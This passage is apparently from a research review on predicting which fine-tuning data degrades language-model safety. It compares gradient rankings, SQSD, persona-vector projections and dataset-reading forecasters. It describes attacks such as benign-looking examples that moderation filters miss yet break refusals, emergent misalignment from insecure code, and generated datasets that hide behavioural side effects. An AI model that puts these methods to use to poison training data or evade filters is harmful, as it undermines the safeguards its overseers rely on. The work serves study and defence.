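The damage from self-influence examples lasted longer than the damage from two-anchor examples. Guan and colleagues trained the model on 100 chosen examples and then on 2,000 medical questions and answers. With the lowest learning rate for the medical training, harmfulness was 3.39 after the self-influence selection and 2.13 after the two-anchor selection, compared with 1.31 without the 100 examples. With the highest rate, it was 2.78 after the self-influence selection and 1.62 after the two-anchor selection. Examples chosen using Llama-2-7B-Chat also raised harmfulness in models from four other families or generations, and in Llama-2-70B-Chat. Mixing them into 2,000 ordinary Dolly examples at a ratio of 1 per cent was enough to raise harmfulness.

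Three moderation models flagged none of the 100 chosen examples, though they flagged 91 to 95 of 100 openly harmful ones. The practical reason to screen by gradient is that the text of the chosen examples contains nothing harmful to find. Adding as few as five safe answers to the training set made the fine-tuned model less harmful.

### Insecure code and its harmless counterpart

Training a model on insecure code can lead to broad misbehaviour, called emergent misalignment, but this doesn't happen if the prompts ask for the same code for teaching or security testing. The answers in the two datasets are identical, so a screen based on their text can't separate the datasets. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) tested whether gradients can separate them.

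Giordani computed gradients for 400 examples of each kind on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, before any training on insecure code. To keep the calculation manageable, Giordani used only one weight matrix in the last attention layer, which has 26 million of the model's 32 billion parameters. Giordani then subtracted the average gradient across all examples from each gradient and compared the results by cosine similarity. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often unrelated or pointed in opposite directions. Giordani interprets this as a sign that training on the two datasets would push the model in opposing directions.

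Subtracting the average gradient could produce the opposition by itself. Suppose the insecure examples have gradients near (10, 1) and the educational ones near (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so training on either would move the model in almost the same direction. Subtracting the average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. When two groups are the same size, this step always makes their averages exactly opposite. The experiment therefore shows that the prompt changes the gradient in a consistent way, but not that the two datasets would push the model in opposite directions.

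The mark might not reflect intent either. The educational prompts contain stock phrases, such as a note that the code has deliberate vulnerabilities, and any systematic difference in wording can change the gradient. Giordani acknowledges that structural differences between the datasets could explain the pattern and calls the evidence circumstantial.

The gradients are part of a larger argument that training on insecure code erodes earlier safety training instead of teaching the model something new. Giordani found that the model trained on insecure code assigned toxic answers an average log-probability of −165, close to the original base model's −171 and much higher than the aligned model's −235. However, harmless Alpaca answers showed a similar pattern, at −82 for the insecure-code model, −95 for the base model and −124 for the aligned model, so the shift isn't specific to harmful behaviour.

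Forecasting emergent misalignment would require comparing the gradients of the code with those of the misaligned answers, which Giordani did not do. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Follow the Gradient* for insecure code and matched secure code. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example's gradient was more similar to those of the misaligned answers 60 per cent of the time for a Qwen model and 87 per cent for a Mistral model. However, they took these gradients after the models had already trained on the insecure code.

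## Ranked re-tests on newer models

He and colleagues compared their top 100 examples with the bottom 100 and with random ones. This tests whether the two ends of the ranking differ, but not whether the tens of thousands of examples in between are in the right order. An attacker needs only the top of the list, but a firm that cleans its training data also needs the middle to be ranked correctly, because after dropping the riskiest fifth it still trains on the rest.

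In a ranked test, researchers score every example in the dataset, sort the examples by score, cut the list into equal parts and fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each part. If the scores are good, the attack success rate should fall steadily from the highest-scoring part to the lowest. Nayak and colleagues ran this kind of test on LESS with loss as the outcome, whereas the outcome here is refusals.

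Five parts can be ordered in 120 ways, so a random ranking passes about once in 120 tries. A good ranking can also fail because of noise. If the true rates are 30, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, and each measured rate varies by about five points from run to run, the measured rates will come out in the right order less than half of the time. A count of passes is therefore more informative when reported with a measure of how wrong the order was.

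### How SQSD scores an example

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reports the largest ranked test of refusals. It introduces a scoring method called SQSD (Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation), which uses the difference between two complete sets of weights instead of the average gradient of a few anchor examples, which He and colleagues compared gradients with.

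The researchers fine-tuned the starting model $\theta_0$ on 3,000 harmful examples and subtracted the old weights from the new ones to get a danger direction, $V_{\text{danger}}$. They did this with two collections of harmful conversations, Aegis and BeaverTails, which gave two versions of the score. They got a safety direction, $V_{\text{safety}}$, the same way from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair to the other. To check the directions, they added multiples of them to the starting weights. Adding more of the danger direction made all three models less safe. Adding more of the safety direction made Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct safer, but Llama-2-7B-Chat was already so safe that it responded predictably only to small additions.

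To score a candidate example $z$, they go through four steps:

1. Compute the gradients of its loss for LoRA's two factors, $A$ and $B$.
2. Work out how one plain gradient step would change each weight matrix $m$. Without the tiny product of the two changes, this is $\Delta W_m(z) \approx -\eta\,(B\nabla_A + \nabla_B A)$.
3. Scale this change to length one and compare it with the danger and safety directions for the same matrix, also scaled to length one.
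4. Add up the results over all the matrices:

$$\text{SQSD}(z)=\sum_m \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\|\Delta W_m(z)\|}\cdot\big(\hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\big).$$

This is still a first-order method. The weight change from a whole run is the sum of many small steps, so using the danger direction is like using an anchor set of 3,000 harmful examples with gradients taken throughout the run.

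Step 3 differs from the forecast because it gives every matrix equal weight. Suppose a model has two matrices and the danger direction is equally long in both. A candidate changes one matrix by a length of 0.01, with a cosine of 0.5 to the danger direction, and the other by a length of 1, with a cosine of −0.2. The dot product is proportional to 0.005 − 0.2 = −0.195, so the update moves the model away from danger. But the cosines sum to +0.3, so Step 3 would classify the candidate as dangerous.

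The scaling is still necessary. Without it, the gap in attack success rate between the highest and lowest fifths of Dolly shrank from 68.7 to 12.5 points on Qwen3-8B, and the highest-scoring answers averaged only 12 tokens. The researchers trace this bias toward short answers to two tokens that usually have a high loss in them, the first token and the end-of-answer marker. In a long answer, these are averaged with many easy tokens.

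SQSD needs a good deal of training before it can score anything. Besides the runs that produce the directions, it needs a sensitive point, meaning a set of weights at which a small movement along a direction changes safety a lot. For the danger term, the researchers ran a pilot fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples, saved the model every 150 steps and looked for the stretch where safety fell fastest per unit of movement. For Qwen3-8B they chose step 5,850 of about 6,250. For the safety term they chose a point partway along the safety direction. The two terms therefore use gradients at different weights, neither of them the starting model's. When the researchers used less sensitive points on Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring fifth of Dolly gave an attack success rate of 38.4 per cent instead of 71.3.

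In some settings, they also skipped the most sensitive checkpoint because its scores did not rank the data consistently. Their labels indicate that this happened in three of 12 settings, but the order in which they list the checkpoints suggests five. In those settings, they chose the starting checkpoint after seeing how well it ranked the data, so the results make SQSD look somewhat better than it is. They did not tune the older gradient ranking in a similar way.

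### Five parts of each dataset

The researchers took 5,000 examples each from Dolly and Alpaca, split each set by score into five parts of 1,000, with the highest scores in part 1, and trained on each part for ten epochs with LoRA. They measured the attack success rate on CategoricalHarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions, with Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The table compares the BeaverTails version of SQSD with their re-implementation of He and colleagues' gradient ranking.

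| Model and dataset | Ranking | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | SQSD | 71.27 | 29.45 | 10.18 | 7.27 | 2.55 |
| | Gradient | 3.45 | 28.91 | 38.73 | 22.36 | 15.64 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | SQSD | 50.91 | 19.09 | 18.73 | 7.27 | 3.27 |
| | Gradient | 2.36 | 4.55 | 26.36 | 8.00 | 5.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | SQSD | 79.82 | 57.27 | 37.45 | 5.27 | 4.73 |
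| | Gradient | 56.55 | 50.36 | 35.64 | 22.18 | 16.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | SQSD | 65.82 | 27.27 | 25.45 | 9.64 | 0.36 |
| | Gradient | 33.09 | 27.27 | 18.18 | 37.64 | 26.73 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | SQSD | 45.27 | 14.73 | 5.45 | 2.55 | 0.36 |
| | Gradient | 22.36 | 4.36 | 4.73 | 2.00 | 11.82 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | SQSD | 30.00 | 1.45 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| | Gradient | 5.27 | 3.64 | 1.45 | 1.64 | 6.00 |

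Across both danger directions, SQSD's rates fell steadily from the part it ranked most dangerous to the part it ranked safest in 10 of 12 settings. The gradient ranking's rates fell steadily in one of six. Noise can't account for the difference. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the parts averages above 0.97 for SQSD and 0.12 for the gradient ranking. On Qwen3-8B with Dolly, the fifth of the data that the gradient ranking marked as most dangerous was the safest, at 3.45 per cent, and the middle fifth was the most dangerous, at 38.73 per cent.

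The researchers also ranked the examples with a reward model, a separate model that reads an answer and rates its safety. With this ranking, the rates fell steadily in only one of six settings. But the average gap between the first and last fifths was 43.8 points, compared with 44.5 for the Aegis version of SQSD and 55.3 for the BeaverTails version. Much of the difference between the safest and most dangerous fifths of the data can therefore be detected from the text, without gradients.

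The gradient ranking also did badly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model that He and colleagues used, so the age of the model does not fully explain the ranking's failure. On AdvBench, their benchmark, training on the top fifth of Alpaca gave a rate of 14.0 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent for their top 100 examples. Both figures can be right, because those 100 examples were roughly the top 0.2 per cent of Alpaca, and the highest-ranked examples can be dangerous even if the rest are poorly ordered. Training with LoRA instead of updating all the weights may also have reduced the damage.

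The re-implementation also differs from the original by subtracting a candidate's similarity to two sets of safe examples instead of one, so whatever harmful answers and refusals have in common no longer cancels. Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.30 to the harmful anchor and 0.20 to refusals, and another has −0.10 to both. With one safe set they score 0.10 and 0, but with two similar safe sets they score −0.10 and 0.10, so their order reverses. The researchers did not test how much this mattered.

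On each of the other two benchmarks, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, SQSD's rates fell steadily in nine of 12 settings. (The paper marks ten on HEx-PHI, but in one of them the rate rises from 23.1 to 26.9 between the third and fourth parts.) The gradient ranking again passed in one of six settings on each benchmark, both times on Llama-3.1 with Dolly.

SQSD scores also transferred between models, as LESS's did between similar ones. Scores from Llama-3.1 ordered Alpaca correctly for Qwen3-8B, and scores from Qwen3-8B ordered Dolly correctly for Llama-3.1. Scores from Qwen3-8B also carried over to Qwen3-32B, where the rate fell from 28.9 per cent for the first part to 2.0 per cent for the last.

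### Top, bottom and random

The five-part test has no random sample for comparison. *DataShield* supplies one for the same gradient ranking on the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained each model with LoRA on the top 1,000, the bottom 1,000 and a random 1,000 examples. These are the attack success rates on DirectHarm4, a benchmark of openly harmful requests:

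| Model and dataset | Before | Top 1,000 | Random 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.8 | 51.3 | 36.8 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.0 | 28.5 | 26.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.5 | 37.3 | 26.3 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.8 | 79.3 | 37.0 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.0 | 75.8 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 9.5 | 72.5 | 26.8 | 46.5 |

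The top-ranked examples did more damage than random ones in all six settings, though by only two points on Llama-3.1 with Alpaca. For every model, the bottom-ranked examples were safer than random ones on Alpaca but more dangerous on Dolly. In He et al.'s own ranking of Dolly, the bottom examples were also more dangerous than random ones on Llama-2.

The two re-tests gave conflicting results about which parts of the ranking are dangerous on Dolly. For Qwen3-8B, the ends were safe and the middle was dangerous, while for Qwen2.5-7B, both ends were more dangerous than a random sample. The models belong to neighbouring generations of one family, so the difference more likely comes from how the two groups implemented the ranking and trained on it, but neither group investigated this.

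The practical use of a ranking is to filter training data, and here the gradients helped only a little. The DataShield researchers removed the top-scoring 20 per cent from 10,000 examples and trained Llama-3.1 on the rest. The rate on DirectHarm4 fell from 61.8 to 52.0 per cent for Alpaca and from 80.5 to 71.5 for Dolly, compared with 11.0 before any fine-tuning. Some Dolly figures for the other two models are identical to the last digit across different methods, which suggests a copying error, so they are best ignored.

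### Early drift and late collapse

The SQSD paper also uses its danger directions to track a model through ordinary fine-tuning. At regular points, it measures how far the weights have moved along the danger direction and rates the model's answers to harmful questions with a reward model that scores safer answers higher.

Qwen3-8B lost safety in two phases when fine-tuned on 5,000 Dolly examples. The weights first moved quickly, from 0 to 6 units along the danger direction, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the safety score fell below 1. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports the same pattern for Qwen3-8B and Llama-2 on both Dolly and Alpaca, and for Llama-3.1 on Dolly. On Alpaca, Llama-3.1 lost safety more evenly.

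A forecast that extrapolates from early harm would be far too low. Qwen3-8B starts with a safety score of about 5. After training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, it ended about 8 units along the danger direction, with a score of 3.8. In a separate run on 50,000 examples, it ended about 12 units along, with a score of −0.3. The score therefore fell by 1.2 points over the first eight units and 4.1 over the next four, which is about seven times as much per unit, although this compares the ends of two different runs.

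The collapse doesn't have to mean that the model's outputs respond non-linearly to the change in weights. A model refuses when its margin in favour of refusing is positive, so harm can appear suddenly even if the margin falls at a constant rate. Suppose the margins on a set of harmful prompts average 3, with a standard deviation of 1, and each unit of drift lowers all of them by 1:

| Drift | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
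|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Prompts answered | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% |

The first unit of drift adds about 2 percentage points to the attack success rate and the third adds 34. A linear forecast would predict the margin exactly here but would be useless for the attack success rate. The margin forecast would still rank datasets correctly, because a larger fall in the margin always means the model answers more prompts. A score can therefore pass a ranked test without predicting the amount of harm.

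The quiet first phase also makes safety tests after a short trial run less reliable, because most of the drift may happen before any harm shows. This phase may explain why SQSD works better with gradients taken late in a pilot run than with gradients from less sensitive points, much as LESS works better after a warmup.

Springer and colleagues' quartic law also predicts little damage at first and rapid damage later, but in their theory this is because the weights hardly move in the sensitive directions at first. In these measurements, movement along the danger direction is fastest at the start.

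It is unclear how much of the drift has to do with danger. The researchers made the danger direction by supervised fine-tuning, which may move the weights partly in a common direction on almost any dataset, such as towards answering whatever the prompt asks. They made the safety direction with DPO, and this difference in training could be why ordinary fine-tuning hardly moved the weights along it. They did not include a direction from fine-tuning on harmless data, which would have been a useful control.

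### Low-ranked examples on Llama-3.1

Guo and colleagues tested whether a model stays safe when fine-tuned on the lowest-ranked examples. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs and measured the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They also used two versions of the model that they had given extra refusal training, one on 256 harmful requests and the other on about 10,000. They ranked the examples with two methods, one that measures similarity to the gradients of harmful answers and Guan and colleagues' score, which is based on an example's own gradient.

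| Model | Before | Random 100 | Lowest 100, harmful similarity | Lowest 100, own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| Extra training, 256 requests | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| Extra training, 10,000 requests | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

The examples least similar to harmful answers did 9 to 29 points less damage than random ones, but the rate still exceeded 52 per cent every time. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict between a candidate's gradient and safety affects how severe the damage is, but that damage can occur without it.

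This result is weaker evidence against gradient forecasts than it looks. The similarity ranking used only a harmful anchor, which had already failed in He and colleagues' tests, and Guo and colleagues did not try adding refusals as a second anchor. Guan and colleagues' score contains no information about refusals. Guo and colleagues also write that the top-ranked examples did comparable damage but give no figures for them.

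Their explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the last layers, which turn that recognition into a refusal. They measured how sensitive refusals are to small weight changes with the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix. Refusal training had lowered this eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, it rose 11.2 times in the output matrix of the last layer's feed-forward block, compared with 1.2 times for a model trained to answer science questions. If their explanation is right, sensitivity measured on the starting model understates how fragile refusals will become.

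Part of the change could reflect how confident the model is. The gradient of a refusal with probability $p$ contains the factor $1-p$, which is small when the model is confident, and the Fisher matrix contains the square of that factor. A fall in $p$ from 0.99 to 0.967 would therefore raise the sensitivity about elevenfold with nothing else changing. Confidence alone would not explain why the middle layers became less sensitive at the same time.

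Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one and recovered 96.9 per cent of the refusal margin. This result was almost certain, because the model computes its next token directly from that state. The recovery tests are better evidence. After a 100-example fine-tuning, ten refusal examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without any training, cut the rate from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent on one model and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent on another. These results fit the idea that the damage mostly affects how answers begin.

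### Data against training settings

Changing the training method made a bigger difference than changing the data in Guo and colleagues' experiments. With 100 random Alpaca examples, switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA cut the standard Llama-3.1 model's attack success rate from 75.4 to 2.4 per cent. The gap was smaller with 5,000 examples, at 71.2 per cent for full fine-tuning and 44.8 per cent for LoRA.

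The LoRA runs also used a learning rate four times as high as the full fine-tuning runs and a batch size of 32 instead of 20. Full fine-tuning was unusually destructive, lowering the model's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0 after 100 examples and to 28.0 after 5,000. With LoRA, the scores were 68.2 and 65.3. Few people would deploy a model that had lost as much as the fully fine-tuned one. The LoRA model may also have stayed safe with 100 examples because it learned little from them, but Guo and colleagues did not measure how much it learned.

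Milder training settings can prevent much of the damage even with full fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) adjusted the batch size, learning rate, number of epochs and gradient accumulation (averaging gradients over several batches before each step) while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly. The attack success rate, which they measured by searching answers for refusal phrases, fell from 16.0 to 4.6 per cent, while scores for general helpfulness stayed similar. They suggest that large, noisy steps push a model out of a "safety basin", a region around the starting weights where it still refuses harmful requests. The rate also depended on the data. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, left it at zero, compared with 16.0 per cent for Dolly and 18.5 per cent for Alpaca.

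The SQSD experiments separate the effects of training settings and data more cleanly. On Qwen3-8B with Dolly, lowering the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00001 cut the attack success rate for the most dangerous fifth of the data from 71.3 to 13.9 per cent. The five parts stayed in the same order at every learning rate tested, so in this case the learning rate changed the amount of harm but not which part of the data caused the most.

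Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the questions in Dolly and Alpaca with the same settings, once with the original answers and once with answers the model wrote itself. Training on its own answers did much less harm. A first-order forecast predicts this, because the loss gradient averages out to zero over answers sampled from the model's own distribution, so training on them should on average hardly move the model.

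Most of these experiments train for a fixed number of epochs without checking whether the model has learned its task. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that such arbitrary choices make the results hard to interpret. They trained four models with LoRA on five datasets. Four of the datasets have answers that a program can check, so they could choose settings by accuracy, as a practitioner would. Harm generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. When they chose the most accurate version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 45.9 to 68.5 per cent, while its share of harmful answers rose only from 5.1 to 6.9 per cent.

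The recovery in later epochs doesn't fit the two-phase pattern, in which safety collapses late. The two groups used different data, measures and settings, so both results may hold where they were measured. Still, the mismatch means that a forecast of the harm from fine-tuning on a given dataset is incomplete without the number of steps and the learning rate.

### What limits the comparison

The three re-tests of gradient rankings differ in almost every setting that affects the attack success rate. The step counts below are calculated from the training set and batch sizes.

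| Test | Examples | Training | Steps | Learning rate | Main benchmark | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five parts, SQSD | 1,000 | LoRA, 10 epochs | 1,250 | 0.00005 | CategoricalHarmfulQA | Llama Guard 3 |
| Top, random and bottom 1,000 | 1,000 | LoRA, 3 epochs | about 190 | 0.0001 | DirectHarm4 | Llama Guard 3 |
| Lowest 100 on Llama-3.1 | 100 | All weights, 5 epochs | 25 | 0.00005 | HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini |

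The test that first supported He and colleagues' ranking trained for 25 steps, and the five-part test trained for 50 times as long. Gradients from the starting model should be least reliable in a run that long, so the older ranking's failure on Qwen3-8B is evidence about long LoRA runs and may not apply to short ones.

The choice of benchmark can change the result even for a single trained model. In the SQSD experiments, Qwen3-8B trained on the third part of Alpaca had an attack success rate of 18.7 per cent on CategoricalHarmfulQA, 27.6 on HEx-PHI and 76.0 on AdvBench. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K was safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another.

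Judges make systematic mistakes too. After training on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, some Qwen3 models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. This matters in ranked tests whenever a score puts examples with short answers in the same part, because training on that part may teach the model to answer everything in a word or two. Short answers can also bias the measured attack success rate downwards. After training on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the shortest answers, about three tokens each, Qwen3-8B had a rate of only 1.8 per cent.

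Results also vary by chance. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly with five random seeds, the resulting models fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of unsafe requests after four epochs. The five-part tables give one figure for each part and don't show the spread between runs, so gaps of a few points between neighbouring parts may be noise. The gap between 3.45 and 38.73 per cent on Qwen3-8B is too large to be noise.

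## Forecasts that do not compare gradients with a target

Gradient similarity requires a backward pass for every candidate example, and comparisons that need less compute sometimes work as well. Word matching was better than gradient similarity at finding the documents that state a fact. Hidden-state matching found Alpaca examples that damaged refusals at least as much as those found by gradient similarity. Researchers have also tried to forecast behaviour from a dataset's hidden states, its text, or the results of earlier fine-tuning runs.

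### Adding a dataset's average hidden state

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict, without changing any weights, how fine-tuning on a whole dataset will affect a model. Their hardest test data came from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs never mention it. For example, they told a model to love pandas, had it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a model on those lists. They also used datasets with a hidden preference for New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK.

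The forecast takes four steps:

1. Run the starting model on each training example and record the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
2. Average these states over the dataset to get one vector $h^{(l)}$ for each layer $l$.
3. Ask the starting model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and add $\alpha h^{(l)}$ to its activations at every layer as it answers.
4. Count how often the answers show the behaviour.

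The idea is that the average carries weak traces of the hidden preference and that adding it to the activations amplifies them. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as percentages of answers that name the favoured thing or, in the last four rows, are unsafe:

| Dataset | Before | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
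| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Harmless instructions about safety | 40.8 | 41.9 | 47.3 |
| Harmless instructions on other topics | 40.8 | 44.9 | 52.1 |
| Secure code | 40.8 | 47.9 | 45.1 |
| Insecure code | 40.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close to the real results. For Reagan, the forecast was a rise of 13 points, but the real rise was 89 points. The forecast for New York City was in the wrong direction. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, however, the forecast for pandas was 23.2 per cent and the real rate was 63.4 per cent.

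Part of the New York City error comes from how Wang and colleagues choose $\alpha$. They try values from 0 to 8 and keep the one that increases the behaviour most while the model still writes coherently. If the resulting change is below a threshold, they forecast no change. The method therefore cannot forecast a fall. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut the model's preference for New York City, to 0.8 per cent, but the method forecast no change.

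On the safety data, the forecast ordered the datasets correctly within each pair, but it rated the two instruction sets as more dangerous than the two code sets, although the code did more damage. The vector's direction did not always matter. For the instructions about safety, subtracting the vector raised the unsafe rate to 48.0 per cent, slightly more than adding it did. Any moderate disturbance of the activations may weaken refusals a little, although a random vector lowered the unsafe rate to 35.7 per cent.

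An average also contains no information about how much training will follow. With $\alpha=2$, the Reagan forecast was 17.6 per cent whether it used four examples or 256, but a real run on four examples would presumably do far less than the run on all 8,747. The forecast doesn't depend on the learning rate either, although the learning rate strongly affected the damage in the SQSD experiments.

### Projecting examples onto a trait

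Persona vectors are directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. Anthropic researchers introduced them in 2025 and used them to find training data that would bring out a trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, restate their score, the projection difference. For a training prompt $x$ with answer $y$, it is

$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big],$$

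where $v$ is the trait's direction, $a$ is the hidden state and $y'$ is the answer the model itself gives before fine-tuning. Suppose that one training answer projects to 2.0 on the evil direction and the model's own answer to 1.9, while for another prompt the figures are 1.2 and 0.2. The first training answer looks more evil, but the model already answers that way and has little to learn from it. The projection difference is 0.1 for the first and 1.0 for the second.

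The score is closer to gradient similarity than it looks. One training step on $z$ changes the trait's activation on a test prompt $x'$ by about

$$-\eta\,v^{\top}\big[J(x')\,J(z)^{\top}\big]\,\nabla_a\ell(z),$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the hidden state with respect to the parameters, and $\nabla_a\ell(z)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state. Kowal and colleagues replace the bracket with the identity matrix, then replace the remaining gradient with the difference between the two hidden states. The bracket is a tangent kernel for the hidden layer, and it measures how far training on $z$ carries over to $x'$. Without it, the score is the same for every test prompt.

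They tested the score on datasets that were half harmless examples and half misaligned ones (biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or school maths with wrong answers). They ranked the examples, removed those at one end of the ranking, retrained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA and had a judge rate how evil the new model was. Projection did better than influence functions when the training data was close to the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. It was less reliable on the maths data, as one would expect of a score that leaves out the carry-over between prompts. The best method in these tests was a hybrid that uses the trait's direction as the target of an influence function.

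The influence functions used the fine-tuned model's own answers as targets, so this is not a test of gradient forecasts made before training. Projection does not use those answers. The influence functions also include an approximate inverse Hessian, unlike the plain dot product.

On real conversations from Open Assistant, an even simpler score, the projection of the training answer alone, did best. Qwen2-7B scored 67 on a conversation test whether it was fine-tuned on the full dataset or on only the 5 per cent of data that scored safest. Its evil score was 2.3 out of 100 with the full dataset and 0.8 with the 5 per cent, both very low.

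*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) compares the training gradient with a persona vector, instead of a target's gradient, to forecast whether a defence will work. The defence adds a trait's direction to the activations during training, so that fine-tuning pushes the weights less towards the trait. Judging by the cosines, adding the evil direction would protect against both evil and sycophancy, while adding the sycophancy direction would protect only against sycophancy. Fine-tuning confirmed this. In another case, though, the cosine was favourable but the defence was weak.

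### Similarity to the original safety data

Refusals might survive fine-tuning better if the new data is unlike the data that taught the model to refuse. To test this, *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* built safety-trained models from scratch. The researchers started with Llama-2-7B's base version and trained it on 52,000 general instructions mixed with refusals and other safe answers to harmful prompts. For each new dataset, they compared hidden states and chose the 5,000 safety examples most similar to it, the 5,000 least similar or a random 5,000. The resulting models were about equally safe at first, with harmfulness scores near 7 per cent. After fine-tuning on the new data, the scores were:

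| New data | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All 7,774 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| Alpaca plus some safety examples | 27.7 | 23.0 | 17.3 | 21.7 |
| List-style examples | 74.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| Openly harmful examples | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 64.0 |

The paper's headline reduction of 10.33 points matches the second row, where the fine-tuning data included extra safety examples as a defence. Without those examples, the gap on Alpaca is 5 points, and the order reverses on openly harmful data. With 1,000 safety examples instead of 5,000, the random set did worst on Alpaca, at 56.3. In three of the four rows, using all the safety data beat using only the least similar part.

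The experiment varied the safety data and kept the new data fixed, so it is evidence about which safety-trained model to pick for a known task, not about which of several new datasets is the most dangerous.

### Reading the dataset

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked whether a language model can forecast harm by reading the training data. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, with multiple-choice questions. The forecasting model gives the probability that fine-tuning will make a failure clearly more common. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a random case where this happened than to a random case where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5.

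Frontier models that read 100 examples and answered directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Chen and colleagues scored 0.80 by splitting the problem up. One language model searches the whole dataset for suspicious patterns, and another rates how coherently these push towards each failure. To predict a given failure, a logistic regression combines its rating with the highest rating for any failure, how often the failure appeared in earlier runs, and how often the target model already shows it. They trained the regression on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with unfamiliar datasets.

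The regression relies almost entirely on the highest rating for any failure, so it mostly detects whether a dataset is corrupting in general. Many of the datasets contained answers that the researchers wrote to show a failure, and a careful reader can find these answers. The data in Wang and colleagues' experiments had no such content, and GPT-4o found nothing even after they told it that preferences can pass through hidden signals.

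Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, generated 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way. On 64 of these, machine learning researchers identified the side effect in 63 per cent of trials and a frontier language model did so in 86 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

One of their methods for generating the data uses gradient similarity. A language model learns to rewrite training answers, and its reward for each rewrite is how much a single training step on it would raise the probability of answers that show the behaviour, relative to neutral answers. This is a first-order forecast with two sets of reference answers, much like He and colleagues' two-anchor score. The method succeeded consistently across the eight behaviours, which suggests the forecast is good enough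 to build harmful datasets from harmless-looking text.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) examines preference data, where each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. It searches the model's internal features for concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. This produces hypotheses about which behaviors a model will learn, such as weaker resistance to jailbreaks, but not about how strongly it will learn them.

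### Learning from earlier runs

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) trains a model built from decision trees to predict a fine-tuned model's final test score from 24 numbers. Fourteen are statistics of the dataset, including its size, its share of near-duplicates and how improbable it is under the starting model. The other ten are signals from a probe of 100 training steps. One of these signals is the average cosine between the gradients of successive steps. Because it compares training gradients only with each other, it can show whether training is steady but not in which direction it moves the model.

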